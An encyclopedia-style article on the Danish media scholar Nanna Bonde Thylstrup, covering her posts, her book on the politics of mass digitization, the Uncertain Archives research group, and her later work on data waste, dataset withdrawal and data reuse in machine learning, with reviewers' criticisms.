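# Nanna Bonde Thylstrup: academic career and research on digitization, data and machine learning

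## Education, academic posts and the study of mass digitization

Nanna Bonde Thylstrup is a Danish scholar of media and culture. She studies what happens to knowledge, and to power over knowledge, when libraries, companies and public bodies turn books, records and people's behaviour into data. Her first book is about Google Books and other large digital collections. Her later research concerns big data, machine learning datasets and the loss of data. She is associate professor of Modern and Digital Culture at the University of Copenhagen, on a promotion programme that can lead to a full professorship.

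Many descriptions instead place her at Copenhagen Business School (CBS), where she used to work. The mistake is easy to make because booksellers list the May 2024 paperback of her book, Thylstrup (2024), *The Politics of Mass Digitization*, with an author note that still has her at CBS. She had left by October 2023, when a speaker page from the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB, *Nanna Bonde Thylstrup*, listed her at the University of Copenhagen.

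### Degrees and posts

Thylstrup took both her MA and her PhD in Modern Culture at the University of Copenhagen. The university lists no separate degree in literature and gives no year for the MA. Its Faculty of Humanities published her dissertation in November 2014. Her earliest post with a clear date is as an external lecturer at the university's Saxo Institute, which teaches history and related subjects. The byline of the 2014 article *Archival Shadows in the Digital Age* lists her in that role.

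She then moved to Aarhus University, where Paderborn University Library's author records list her as an assistant professor of aesthetics and culture. She was still there when MIT Press published *The Politics of Mass Digitization* (2019) in January 2019. By February 2022 she was associate professor of Communication and Digital Media at CBS, according to *Nanna Bonde Thylstrup* (2022), a biography from the Berlin arts centre HKW. She won a European Research Council grant that year and had returned to Copenhagen by October 2023. The exact months of her moves to Aarhus and CBS are less certain. She has also been a visiting fellow at Duke, Cornell and Columbia, but the years are not published.

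### Some terms

Digitization means turning physical material, such as a printed book, into digital files. Mass digitization means doing this to whole collections at industrial scale. Datafication means recording activities and people as data that someone can store, analyse and sell. Digitization and datafication often happen in the same place. When a library puts a scanned novel online and logs which pages a reader opens and for how long, the scanning is digitization and the logging is datafication.

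Archive theory is the study in the humanities of how archives decide what to keep, who may see it and what anyone can know from it. Thylstrup's 2014 article uses a standard example from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Nineteenth-century prisons kept a file on every inmate. Experts compared the files, sorted inmates into types of delinquent and treated each inmate according to his or her type. On this view, the file helped to make the criminal it described. In much of her work, Thylstrup asks how this argument changes when the files are digital and a company owns them.

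A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples called training data. A scanned library can serve as training data, which is one reason the study of digitized books leads to the study of AI.

### The argument of the dissertation and the book

In her 302-page dissertation, *The Politics of Mass Digitization*, Thylstrup (2014) asked how mass digitization affects the politics of cultural heritage. She argued that it brings people and interests into the archive that had no role there before, and that together they change the routes by which knowledge circulates and the rules it circulates under. She rejected the views that scanning is a neutral technical process and that the politics of museums and libraries carries over to the screen unchanged.

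Thylstrup's claim that the digital transformation of heritage is not neutral is easier to accept than her claim that its politics is of a new kind. Paul Conway (2020), in a review titled *The Politics of Mass Digitization*, points out that she is not the only one to find this transformation political. The second claim needs more support, and she developed a set of concepts to provide it. The main concepts in her dissertation are assemblage, subpolitics and network power. Her book, which Conway calls a thorough reworking of the dissertation, adds infrapolitics.

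An assemblage is a collection of very different parts whose connections could have been otherwise. Seen this way, Google Books is a shifting arrangement of scanners, contracts, library shelves, patents, court cases and search software, and no single part explains the whole. In Thylstrup's account, mass digitization therefore came about through a series of contingencies rather than a single decision. Conway notices that she uses the concept in two ways, as a method for listing the parts and as a claim about how power has changed. The method assumes very little, but the claim about power needs support from the case studies.

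Subpolitics, a term the German sociologist Ulrich Beck popularized, means making political choices outside parliaments and ministries. For example, an engineer who sets the default in a search tool, or a lawyer who drafts a scanning contract, can affect what the public reads without anyone voting on it.

Network power is the pull of a shared standard. The political theorist David Singh Grewal gave the idea its best-known form. For example, if a few libraries adopt a common format for their catalogue records, each library that joins makes the format more useful to the next. Eventually a library that stays out cannot exchange records with the others, so it joins too, although nobody has forced it. In a passage that Conway quotes, Thylstrup describes globalization as a process in which people take part "by choice, but not necessarily voluntarily".

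The book's main term is infrapolitics, which the political scientist James C. Scott had used for the quiet resistance of people with little power, which their rulers do not notice. Thylstrup keeps the idea of politics below the surface but extends it beyond resistance to maintenance and conformity, and she locates it in infrastructure. Extracts from the book in an online notebook, Whiki's *Thylstrup 2018*, include her list of what counts: copyright and trade law, wires and scanners, metadata (the descriptive information attached to a work), algorithms, and even the division between public and private.

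That list is very long, and readers may fairly wonder what it leaves out. Thylstrup knows that "infrastructure" is a loose term. She calls it a "plastic word", a remark the archaeologist Jeremy Huggett borrows when writing about digital infrastructures in archaeology. The concept helps draw attention to dull things that matter, such as file formats, but it gives no rule for telling when a metadata standard matters more than a court ruling, so that has to be judged case by case.

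### Google Books, step by step

Google Books is Google's project to scan the holdings of large libraries and make them searchable. Following one book through the project shows who gains influence and where.

Librarians choose and catalogue a library's books, and the institution's rules determine who may read them. Once the library signs a contract with Google, as dozens have done, the terms of access depend partly on the company and its lawyers. Conway adds that Google demands non-disclosure agreements before it will answer anything beyond the most ordinary technical questions.

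Next an operator scans the pages on equipment that Google's engineers designed. Thylstrup's evidence is weakest for this step. She relied on the few published insider accounts and a handful of patent applications. Conway finds her choice of applications odd, given that Google has filed many hundreds. Patent applications also describe what a company might do, which can differ from what its staff do day to day.

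Software then converts the page images into text, and other software attaches a date, an author and a subject, so people who write software now do part of the cataloguer's job. In a later Danish chapter, *Massedigitaliseringens politikker* ("The politics of mass digitization"), Thylstrup (2022) reports that Google Books has messy metadata and many errors in text recognition. If the software misreads a date, the book turns up in the wrong decade, and a reader who searches by year will miss it.

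Copyright rules that protect authors also led Google to keep records of readers. Rights holders, courts and lawmakers affect how much of a book a reader may see, and Google has to enforce the limit. According to Thylstrup's 2014 article, it did so by logging page views against the reader's IP address and browser cookies.

The article is about this record. Thylstrup separates a "front end", where the reader looks at the past, from a "back end", where the company stores the reader's own past and only it can look. She calls the stored traces a data shadow, after the Hans Christian Andersen tale in which a man's shadow becomes his master. She uses a comparison by the information scholar Michael Zimmer to show how this differs from an ordinary library. His fictional patron Libby asks a librarian one thing and a bookseller another, leaving scattered, incomplete traces, while Netty does everything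 through Google, which can put all her traces together. At the time, Google also tied signed-in readers' searches to their accounts and could combine them with data from Gmail, Maps and its other services.

Thylstrup grants that Google had a better privacy record than other online book services and had won praise for resisting government surveillance. She objects that readers depended on company policy, which a company can change far more easily than a legislature can change a law. This worry is reasonable, but her own article includes a case in which public law did bind the company. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that Google must act on individuals' requests to remove certain links from search results. Thylstrup takes the ruling as a reason for libraries to build forgetting into their preservation plans, both for collections and for the traces readers leave.

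In the last stage, the scanned book becomes a tiny part of a dataset. Google's Ngram Viewer lets anyone chart how often a word appears in the scanned volumes from 1500 to 2019, and researchers have used the same corpus to measure changes in language and culture. The dataset's biases, including its large excess of scientific publications, carry over into any results drawn from it. Thylstrup remarks in her book that institutions increasingly digitize collections primarily for machines to read and only secondarily for people.

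### Europeana and the shadow libraries

Europeana is the European Union's shared portal to the digital collections of museums, libraries and archives. Its setup is nearly the opposite of Google's. The contributing institutions choose what to include, must clear the rights first, and describe their holdings in a common metadata model. Conway puts the collection at more than 58 million digital objects. Nobody at Europeana decides what European culture is, and Thylstrup thinks this shows in the result, which looks like one collection but is in her words "a highly fragmented image of Europe".

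Network power explains more about Europeana than about Google. Institutions join Europeana freely, but they have to fit their records to the shared model if anyone is to find them. In the 2022 chapter, Thylstrup traces the thinking behind this to DigiCULT, a European Commission report. DigiCULT told heritage institutions that their future success depended on interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange data. Thylstrup treats interoperability as a political ideal related to flexibility and efficiency, while most professionals see it as a technical requirement. Europeana also connects its collections to Google, Facebook and Twitter, so a public alternative to Google Books still reaches many of its readers through private platforms.

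The book's third case is a group of shadow libraries, collections that people build and share outside official institutions and often outside copyright law. One man in Russia started Lib.ru to share books. Monoskop grew out of the digital arts scene in Bratislava and covers avant-garde culture. In *Duchamp Is My Lawyer* (2020), the American poet Kenneth Goldsmith recounts that UbuWeb began in 1996, when he wanted a home for hard-to-find concrete poetry.

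Conway considers the inclusion of these sites a brilliant stroke. It strains the book's subject, though, because a hand-picked collection of sound poetry is a strange example of mass digitization if the term means digitization at industrial scale. The case works better as a test of infrapolitics. The people behind shadow libraries seldom lobby for a new copyright law, but build a server and a catalogue that work as if the law were different. This matches the book's practical conclusion that if the politics is in the infrastructure, resistance has to take the form of "infrastructural interventions". The historian Michael J. Kramer quotes this conclusion in *Contingency Plans*, a review essay for the Society for US Intellectual History. Thylstrup doesn't idealize the builders. She finds very little diversity of race and gender anywhere in mass digitization, including in the projects from below.

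In the last part of the book, Thylstrup compares the reader of a digital archive to the flâneur, the idle city stroller in Walter Benjamin's essays. Such a reader may make happy discoveries, but may equally get stuck scrolling and downloading without ever being satisfied. Thylstrup is sceptical of recommendation systems that promise to engineer lucky finds. She also asks who is free to stroll, since the carefree wanderer is assumed to be a man, and usually a white one.

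### What reviewers made of it

Conway, an archives scholar at the University of Michigan, wrote the most detailed of these reviews, and it is very favourable. Conway calls the book a "watershed work", a phrase that Thylstrup's university profile now quotes, but finds its opening history of digitization selective and notes that Thylstrup leaves out the collections that scholars build for their own research. Conway's most serious criticism is that she focuses so closely on the aggregation of digital copies that she passes over how people make them: which copy of a book to scan, at what quality, and with what corrections. Those decisions are infrapolitical by her own definition. Conway has published on this question, which may account for some of the emphasis, but the book does have this gap. Conway also warns readers not to expect technical detail or an account of what mass digitization does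 to the libraries that supply the books.

In Denmark, Maja Bak Herrie (2019), in *Med flâneuren i Massedigitaliseringens labyrinter* ("With the flâneur in the labyrinths of mass digitization"), praised the book's excellent humanistic reading and its attention to small, odd projects alongside the giant ones. Herrie also noted that the book is neither a full survey nor a technical study. The praise carries slightly less weight because Herrie was then a doctoral student in the same school at Aarhus where Thylstrup taught.

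Kramer discusses the book together with five others on digital history and raises a different difficulty, almost in passing. Thylstrup describes states and companies entangled in shared infrastructure, and library patrons turned into global users, and Kramer remarks that this sounds like neoliberalism. Thylstrup uses the word herself, so the remark does not refute her. But if the new politics of the archive is mainly a local instance of a privatization under way everywhere since the 1990s, it is less distinctive than she claimed in her dissertation. The infrapolitical approach is still defensible if scanners, standards and metadata can be shown to change the outcome, rather than just being where a familiar process occurs.

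Her 2022 chapter partly answers these criticisms by focusing on one supplying institution, the National Library of Norway. The library began digitizing its entire collection in 2006 and expects to finish in 2036. It presents the programme as a public corrective to Google. It also helps to develop an international standard for sharing images, along with mostly large American libraries, and passes its scanned texts to a national language bank for use in machine learning. Thylstrup sees the case for this, since good translation or search tools for so small a language require a large store of Norwegian text. But she asks, without claiming to know, whose interests the library serves when it helps to develop AI, and whether a welfare state can have its own version of interoperability.

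## The Uncertain Archives group and its work on big data

Thylstrup moved from scanned books to big data as a member of Uncertain Archives, a research group at the University of Copenhagen. In 2017 she was a postdoctoral researcher at the university and a core member of the group. Its members asked what theories about archives could explain about big data, the very large collections of records that search engines, phones, sensors and public agencies build up almost continuously. Her own work already dealt with one such collection, Google's logs of what people read in Google Books, which were an archive of readers.

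### Members and money

Kristin Veel led the group, and Thylstrup and Daniela Agostinho were its other core members, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertain Archives* page. The Danish Research Council funded the project from 2015 to 2019. A Carlsberg Foundation fellowship held by Veel from 2019 to 2021 then paid for two PhD students and a series of network events.

Veel earned her PhD at Cambridge and had written a book on information structures in fiction. Agostinho came from Lisbon with a dissertation on the photographic records of Ravensbrück, the Nazi concentration camp for women. Thylstrup brought her knowledge of mass digitization. Her part of the project was to compare the common view of algorithms as simple, neutral mathematics with the view of them as a powerful form of control that outsiders cannot inspect.

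Annie Ring, who teaches German studies at University College London, had written on surveillance and complicity in German culture. Catherine D'Ignazio, then at Emerson College in Boston and later at MIT, is a scholar and software developer who had built tools for teaching people to work with data. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who works on machine translation and other language technology, was to help the humanities scholars understand the technology they were writing about. He and his colleagues also planned to develop software using parts of the WikiLeaks archives, with results intended for newspapers as well as journals.

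Agostinho, D'Ignazio, Ring, Thylstrup and Veel wrote the group's main article and edited its main book. Søgaard is not credited on either. All of the five except D'Ignazio are humanities scholars, so the group's theory comes mostly from the humanities. Thylstrup, Agostinho, Veel and Solveig Gade also edited *(W)archives* (2021), a book on war, archives and contemporary art. The group also helped make teaching material on big data for secondary schools.

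### Mapping a Colony

Thylstrup led a smaller project of her own in these years. Denmark ruled St. Croix, St. Thomas and St. John in the Caribbean for almost 250 years and sold them to the United States in 1917 without holding a referendum in the islands. The official records, photographs and maps went to Copenhagen when the Danish administration left. People in what are now the US Virgin Islands therefore had little access to the archive of their own past, and those who reached it faced a language barrier. A century after the sale, Danish institutions were digitizing the archive.

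In 2016 Thylstrup, the writer Lene Asp and the developer Mace Ojala won one of the first three research grants from Europeana, the portal that Thylstrup analyses in her first book. They used the money to build a website, Mapping Colony. Europeana's report *Mapping a Colony* describes a prototype with 63 points on a map of Denmark and the islands, each leading to stories from the colonial era or the present. The site used images from Europeana's collections. It had no timeline, so visitors moved between places and people.

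The team also looked outside the official archive. According to Mapping a Colony (2017), the contributors included the head of a heritage tourism organization on St. Croix, guides who lead tours of Copenhagen about the slave trade, and the artist La Vaughn Belle. Belle's *Chaney* (2014) takes its name from the shards of colonial china that surface from Virgin Islands soil after heavy rain.

Danish colonizers had started by mapping the islands to document the land they acquired. The team called its work counter-mapping, which means using a map to contest the story presented in earlier maps. In *Hello, world!* (2017), the opening statement on the Mapping Colony site, the team conceded that a map is a colonial way of seeing and that the team's biases left blind spots. Thylstrup told Europeana that the project had failed to produce a fully decolonized map. She blamed the funding structure, the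 make-up of the research group, the lack of time and the form of the map itself.

The team called this a productive failure, which is a little too convenient because the phrase would fit almost any result. Their list of what the first version lacked is more useful. That version showed mainly well-known places and prominent colonial figures, and the team still wanted to add the lives of enslaved people, Black West Indian communities in Copenhagen and places on the African coast. The source material is probably part of the reason, since colonial officials kept the records and had their own views about who should be included. Agostinho has continued to work on the same archives, and Belle is one of the artists in her later book project, according to *Daniela Agostinho*, a profile from the Dutch research institute NIAS.

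### Big data as an archive

Agostinho, D'Ignazio and colleagues set out the group's framework in *Uncertain Archives* (2019), an article in the journal *Surveillance & Society*. The same five people developed it as editors of a book with the same main title (Thylstrup, Agostinho and colleagues, 2021).

The Uncertain Archives group argues that theories of the archive ought to apply to big data. The owner of a big data collection, like someone who runs an archive, gathers records, stores them, sorts them and decides who may see them.

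According to those theories, no archive is complete or neutral, because whoever keeps it chooses which records to keep and which to leave out to suit their own purposes. The editors describe two opposite harms that follow, and the same person could suffer both. Older archives left out many women, members of minorities and people under colonial rule, which denied them recognition. Yet authorities also watched and recorded Black people, immigrants and refugees far more closely than others, and those records brought them under suspicion.

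The editors then apply this to big data. Someone still decides what a sensor logs, which categories a database has and how long the records are kept. But companies now record bodies, movements and moods, which paper archives rarely captured, and they use the records more to predict what people will do than to learn what they did.

The 2019 article divides the resulting uncertainty into the unknown, error and vulnerability. If a city tracks its residents through their phones, for example, the data will omit people without phones, place some residents on the wrong street, and expose everyone recorded to whoever obtains the file. In the group's view, such problems are inherent in big data, so better engineering will not remove them. The editors add that companies and governments offer big data as a cure for uncertainty while also profiting from uncertainty, as when high-frequency trading firms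 use data to exploit sudden market opportunities.

The conclusion is too strong if it covers every error. If all collecting is selective, every dataset has gaps, but it doesn't follow that any given gap has to stay. Google can correct the date of a misdated book, for example. A more defensible version is that correction is never complete, because every fix involves another choice about what to record and how to classify it.

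### What the comparison adds to statistics

A statistician might reply that these problems are already known as sampling bias, where the people in the data differ systematically from the people the study is about, and measurement error, where the recorded value differs from the true one. If the archive comparison only gives these problems new names, it isn't very useful.

In *Error*, her entry in the 2021 book, Thylstrup argues that big data firms no longer try to fix errors but work with them, often preferring a mediocre answer now to a good one later. She quotes a 2013 book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who present this as a trade-off in which analysts can accept more measurement error because such large datasets reduce sampling error.

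Ordinary statistics is enough to show where that trade-off fails. If an analyst averages *n* independent records, each of which is wrong by a constant amount *b* plus random noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + σ²/*n*. Adding records shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the average stays biased however many records there are.

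Thylstrup's point changes the target of the criticism. If the industry already accepts errors in big data, pointing them out achieves little, and it makes more sense to ask whom they harm. An advertiser loses almost nothing by guessing a customer's age wrong, but police software that misidentifies someone may do that person serious harm.

The archive comparison is more useful when the categories themselves are the problem. D'Ignazio's *Outlier* begins with the statistical meaning of the word, a data point that doesn't fit the pattern. Standard advice is to find out why it doesn't fit before deleting it, because it may be a recording mistake or a real variation. She applies this to people who are neither men nor women. They look like outliers in a small dataset, but any large population will include some, so a database designer should expect them.

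D'Ignazio's best example is Facebook. In 2014 the company expanded its gender options from two to 58 for English speakers in the US and UK. For several years its database still converted the new options to "male" or "female", and advertisers saw only a 1 or a 2. Every user had a valid code, so by the database's definitions there was no measurement error. The fault was in the decision to have two codes, the kind of decision archive theorists study. Part of this problem is what social scientists call construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. But that term focuses on the quality of the measure, and D'Ignazio also wants to know who chose it and whom it served.

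Her numbers are less convincing. She estimates that nine million people in the US are not both heterosexual and cisgender (identifying with the sex they were assigned at birth). Most of them are counted because of their sexual orientation, and many transgender people are men or women, so the figure greatly overstates how many people a two-option gender field leaves out.

The two approaches can also lead to different remedies. The obvious statistical remedy for underrepresentation is to collect more data about the group. D'Ignazio accepts this in some cases and even suggests datasets in which minority genders are the majority. But she warns that a few nonbinary people in a small area may be easy to identify, and that in some places this exposure can lead to violence or prison. She thinks it is sometimes best to make the question about gender optional or not to ask it. These are the group's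 two harms again, since being in the archive can hurt people as much as being left out, even if the dataset is perfectly representative and accurate.

The comparison is limited because archive theory provides no way to measure how large an error is or determine whether it would change a result. D'Ignazio's entry works well because she combines population estimates with feminist theory.

### The keyword book and its reviewers

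The 2021 book grew out of the group's workshops and has 61 short entries by 73 contributors, arranged alphabetically from "Abuse" to "Word". Some entries are about much older technology than big data. In "File", Craig Robertson describes how early twentieth-century manufacturers based the depth of filing drawers partly on the length of a female clerk's arms, then advertised the cabinets with pictures of disembodied hands, implying that filing took no thought. In "Stand-In", Olga Goriunova discusses the fingertips that appear by accident in Google Books scans, which belong to the badly paid people who turned the pages. Conway found that Thylstrup's first book says little about how people make the digital copies, and Goriunova's entry supplies a little of what is missing.

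The contributors don't all agree. Louise Amoore looks for an ethics in how algorithms learn what to recognize and what to assume. Brooklyne Gipson, Frances Corry and Safiya Umoja Noble think data ethics puts too much weight on individual designers and users, and call for data justice, including people's right to choose who can know them and how. In her entry on care, Agostinho draws on both positions. She wants the care of records to be part of a struggle for social justice and people to recognize it as labour.

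Reviewers liked the book's range but had doubts about its unity. Herrie (2022), in *A Heteroglossia of Big Data Knowledges*, called it extraordinary in many ways but thought a more cohesive narrative would have strengthened its critique, and that students might find it hard to get into. Giulia Taurino, in a review also titled *Uncertain Archives*, noted that the book has no conclusion and took this as a fitting sign of work in progress. Jessamy Harvey, reviewing it for *Archives and Records*, observed that the entries do not always make their link to archives explicit. Harvey recommended the book for reference libraries but did not think every archivist needed a copy.

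Catriona Gray (2021) raised the most serious problem in *Book Review*. She admired the introduction but found that some entries, such as David Lyon's on surveillance and sorting, never connect their subject to archives or uncertainty. She also wanted the editors to break down the idea of "big data", since many contributors write more about software than about data. She noted that the book leaves open whether a "big data archive" is only the data or the whole system of people and machines around it. Gray thought it was perhaps right to leave this open. But doing so weakens the argument, because the claim that big data collections are archives becomes harder to test as the word "archive" covers more. Thylstrup's long list of what counts as infrapolitics has the same weakness.

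### Later work in pairs

Members of the core group have continued to write together. In *Vexed Intimacies*, Agostinho and Thylstrup (2024) write about encounters with datasets and the remains in them. Agostinho had earlier used "archival encounter" for the ethical relation between a colonial photograph and the person who looks at it today, and the chapter extends that vocabulary to datasets.

The other recent chapter, Thylstrup and Veel's *Archives* (2025), is for criminologists. They start from the same idea as Foucault's example of the prison files, and therefore hold that anyone who studies crime data is also studying crime control. In one of their two cases, which concerns domestic abuse, a survivor told researchers that an abuser had found deleted emails to a friend by going through "the archives". The same messages might have served as evidence in court, so much depends on which of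 the two people can control what stays deleted.

Their second case is a facial recognition programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Os Keyes and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programme relied on images of sexually exploited children, US visa applicants, and people who had died since their arrest. It also used photographs of people booked on suspicion of a crime. The people in such pictures had not agreed to this use. Nina Toft Djanegara examined booking photos from the US–Mexico border and found it hard to look at them without feeling that they were somehow haunted.

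Thylstrup and Veel describe the case as criminal records becoming training data, but NIST's programme tests existing systems, and test data only measure how well a model has learned. The objection about consent applies to both training and testing. The further claim that police archives shape what a facial recognition system does needs evidence that developers trained their systems on such images or adjusted them to score well on the test.

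## Copenhagen Business School and the turn to machine learning data

From 2019, Thylstrup wrote mostly about what happens to data after its first use, for example when NIST tested software on police booking photographs. In four articles, she examines reused data in the data economy, research datasets, trained models and Danish child protection.

### Digital traces as waste

In *Data out of place* (2019), Thylstrup suggests treating digital traces, such as search logs and location records, as waste, rather than focusing on the usual privacy concerns of who can see the data and whether the person agreed. People leave the traces behind without meaning to, and companies collect and recycle them. The industry similarly calls such records "digital exhaust".

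This change of subject brings in people whom a focus on privacy leaves out. Thylstrup connects data traces to abuse and environmental pollution, and argues that both follow older patterns of gender and colonial rule. Someone who lives beside a dump for discarded servers may be harmed by the data economy even if none of the data is about them. Privacy law does little for that person because it gives rights to the people the data describes.

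The title plays on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who called dirt "matter out of place" in *Purity and Danger* (1966). Shoes, for example, are dirty only when they are somewhere they don't belong, such as the dining table. Many scholars of waste have borrowed the phrase, and some now think it has caused confusion. Discard Studies' *Waste is not “matter out of place”* points out that Douglas said nearly the opposite about rubbish, which belongs on the rubbish heap and so threatens nobody's sense of order. The essay separates three meanings that scholars conflate: how those in power deal with threats, how materials acquire cultural meaning, and where things are.

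This objection applies to data too. Google's business depends on its search logs, so they are where Google wants them. A user may still feel that a record of her late-night searches does not belong with an advertising company. Anyone who calls the record out of place therefore has to say whose idea of order they are applying.

In the essay's history of litter, disposable cans and bottles began turning up in ditches and in cows' stomachs, and public anger threatened the companies that made them. Beverage and packaging firms responded with the Keep America Beautiful campaign, which blamed littering on individual bad habits and did not address production. Advice to be careful about one's digital footprint can similarly make users responsible for records that companies choose to collect.

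In *Is Waste Really Dirt?*, Peeters (2025) defends Douglas against her critics. He reads her as describing particular, unfinished attempts at ordering, and thinks a partial idea of waste can still be useful because it affects what people do with the things they throw away. On that reading, Thylstrup can keep the phrase if she says who is doing the ordering, though her point about recycling doesn't need it. The link between abuse and pollution is weaker, because calling both toxic does not show that they have a common cause.

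Thylstrup also worked with Zeerak Talat, who researches the automatic detection of abusive language. In a commentary on algorithmic regimes, Thylstrup (2024) returns to their 2020 work on how platforms moderate "toxic" content. Douglas's theory fits this case better than search logs, since moderators do remove material for breaking a platform's rules.

### AI REUSE and the smaller projects

At CBS, Thylstrup received a grant from the Independent Research Fund Denmark for AI REUSE, a project on the reuse of data and algorithms in machine learning. She was principal investigator and led the project with Mikkel Flyverbom, also at CBS, and Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University who had contributed to the book Uncertain Archives. Kristian Bondo Hansen joined as an assistant professor in December 2020.

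Copenhagen Business School's official project record, *AI REUSE*, gives the project's dates as 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022, but also describes it as running to 2023. Exposing.ai's *Copenhagen Business School* page gives the end year as 2024. Exposing.ai investigates the face and image datasets that researchers compile from photographs found online, and worked with Thylstrup on the datasets' long-term effects. According to the school's announcement, *MSC researcher Nanna Bonde Thylstrup receives grant for digital research project*, the project would develop a theory of data reuse and then recommendations for the Danish public sector.

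Her University of Copenhagen profile lists three other projects without specifying her role in each:

- **Follow Me** studies 20 aspiring and established Danish digital media creators and their relations with platforms, followers and cultural institutions. It began in September 2022. Copenhagen Business School's *Follow Me* record lists Thylstrup as a partner and gives an end date of August 2026, while Roskilde University has it running until July 2027. Neither record names a funder.
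- **Personalized Intelligence in News** is probably the project that everyone else calls Platform Intelligence in News. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Danish media take control of AI through the PIN project*, the Innovation Fund Denmark supported it, and researchers worked with the publisher JP/Politikens Hus on AI tools that news companies could control themselves. Reuters Institute's *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech* dates the start to October 2020 and the length to three years and nine months, which would take it to the middle of 2024.
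- **Datafied Living**, led by Stine Lomborg at the University of Copenhagen, examines how people in Denmark experience tracking at home, at work and by public institutions. University of Copenhagen records show money from the Independent Research Fund Denmark for 2020–2024 and from the European Research Council for 2021–2025.

Thylstrup also wrote about machine learning in journalism and finance. With Jannie Møller Hartley, she studied how journalists' instincts about news interact with data scientists' methods when publishers use AI to distribute stories. With Hansen, she studied how modellers in finance build machine learning systems from cloud services and open-source software.

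### Why deleting a dataset is not enough

In *The Ethics and Politics of Data Sets*, Thylstrup (2022) brought together recent work on who is in a dataset, who made it and whether the people in it agreed to be included. She named this work critical dataset studies. Engineers, by contrast, tend to treat a dataset as a tool.

Thylstrup's own contribution comes from archive theory. When a dataset causes a scandal, the usual response is to find out who is accountable and delete the files. She thinks this response is necessary but closes the matter too soon, because traces of the data remain elsewhere. She calls for "response-ability", a continuing readiness to respond to the people whose traces are still there.

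Computer scientists have found good evidence that the traces remain. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets used in recognizing faces and people. One was DukeMTMC, which contained video of people walking around Duke University. Researchers continued to use it after its creators withdrew it. In one of the team's counts, at least 116 papers used datasets that other people had derived from it. In a blog post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the team called the withdrawal "only a cosmetic response".

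Microsoft likewise took down MS-Celeb-1M, its large collection of celebrity photographs, in 2019 after criticism. The Princeton team found the original still available through a file-sharing service, along with at least three derived versions that anyone could download.

But these cases may show only that nobody had organized a proper recall. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found that the field had no standard way to withdraw a dataset, although its documentation of new ones had improved. They proposed a procedure that borrows from journals, which attach a notice to a retracted article. Peng and colleagues likewise want someone to look after a dataset throughout its life. If such measures worked, far fewer copies of withdrawn datasets would stay in use, and the remains Thylstrup describes would look more like an administrative failure than a permanent feature of datasets.

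The practical proposals would not remove the problem completely. A notice affects only people who look for it, and it does nothing to a model trained before the recall. Still, the proposals can help a laboratory that finds an old copy of DukeMTMC on its server decide whether to erase it, keep it for auditors or warn its former users. Thylstrup's term, response-ability, doesn't settle that.

### Ink in a lake

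The third article, *Politics of data reuse in machine learning systems* (2022), is about the trained model. Thylstrup wrote it with Hansen, Flyverbom and Amoore. They criticize the assumption, common in business and government, that data can move from one use to the next like a part in a supply chain and that its owner can recall it if something goes wrong. Supporters of reuse regard data that nobody reuses as a wasted resource. In 2022 the European Commission drafted a Data Act to make sharing and reuse easier.

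The four authors found unexpected support in a leaked internal Facebook document, in which privacy engineers compared the company's user data to a bottle of ink mixed from many sources. When someone pours the ink into a lake, which stands for the company's open data systems, it flows everywhere. The engineers asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" They also wondered how anyone could now keep it to the permitted parts of the lake.

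Thylstrup and her co-authors call this kind of situation a reuse entanglement. Data, models and the settings where people use them shape one another, so nobody can cleanly trace or withdraw reused data. The theory comes from Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher who argues that things do not exist separately before they interact. On this view, even what counts as data depends on the algorithms, machines and purposes around it.

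The ink comparison supports a more modest claim than Barad's, because ink is separate until somebody pours it out. The engineers also blamed Facebook's decision to build its systems with "open borders". A company with stricter internal boundaries could have kept better track of its users' data. The case for entanglement in machine learning therefore has to come from how models learn.

The paper's example is an image model, a network that processes a picture in layers. The early layers typically respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and the later ones combine these into whatever the task requires. Because edges and textures occur in almost every picture, engineers often adapt an existing model to a new task by keeping its early layers and training only new later ones.

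Suppose a laboratory trains a network to recognize faces, using photographs from the internet that include one of a woman called Ann. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. After *n* steps the weights are

*w*ₙ = *w*₀ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ),

where *w*₀ is the starting point, η is a small step size and each *g* is a correction calculated from one batch of photographs. Ann's photograph is in batch 50. A second laboratory then takes the early layers and adds new ones that sort pictures of skin conditions. Later the first laboratory deletes all its photographs.

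The deletion changes nothing in either model. Subtracting *g*₅₀ would not remove Ann's influence either, because the laboratory calculated *g*₅₁ and every later correction from weights that her photograph had already altered. Data and model are entangled in this precise sense, which can matter in practice. If most of the faces were light-skinned, the early layers might pick out contrasts better on light skin than on dark skin, and the second model could inherit that weakness even though nobody who built it ever saw the faces.

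Thylstrup and colleagues overstate the effect of a model's earlier learning when they write that it determines how the model behaves in its new domain, since the new layers and the new data also affect its behaviour. Early layers also tend to turn out much alike when trained on different large photo collections, so what remains of Ann may be a tiny change in an edge detector that almost any photograph could have produced.

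### Do better records solve the problem?

Documentation can record where a dataset came from, who collected it and on what terms. A provenance record can also list the models trained on it. With both, the second laboratory would learn that its model's early layers were trained on a withdrawn dataset, and could replace them.

Thylstrup and colleagues doubt that this is enough, mainly because data changes the models that learn from it, so a list of a model's sources doesn't describe what those sources have become inside it. They add that auditing datasets also raises methodological and ethical difficulties. They worry, too, that sorting datasets and algorithms into good and bad gives false comfort, because a model that looks harmless may contain traces of deeply contested data.

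One of their cases concerns the United Nations World Food Programme's partnership with Palantir, an American company that supplies software for surveillance and predictive policing. The agency saw no cause for concern because Palantir would have no access to information about the people receiving aid. The authors reply that data about refugees' movements can raise political problems even when it identifies nobody, for instance if a defence contractor uses it to improve models that it then sells elsewhere. They make a similar point about British plans to open general practice records to researchers and companies. Much of the records' commercial value is in the models they help to refine, which a company may keep after its access ends.

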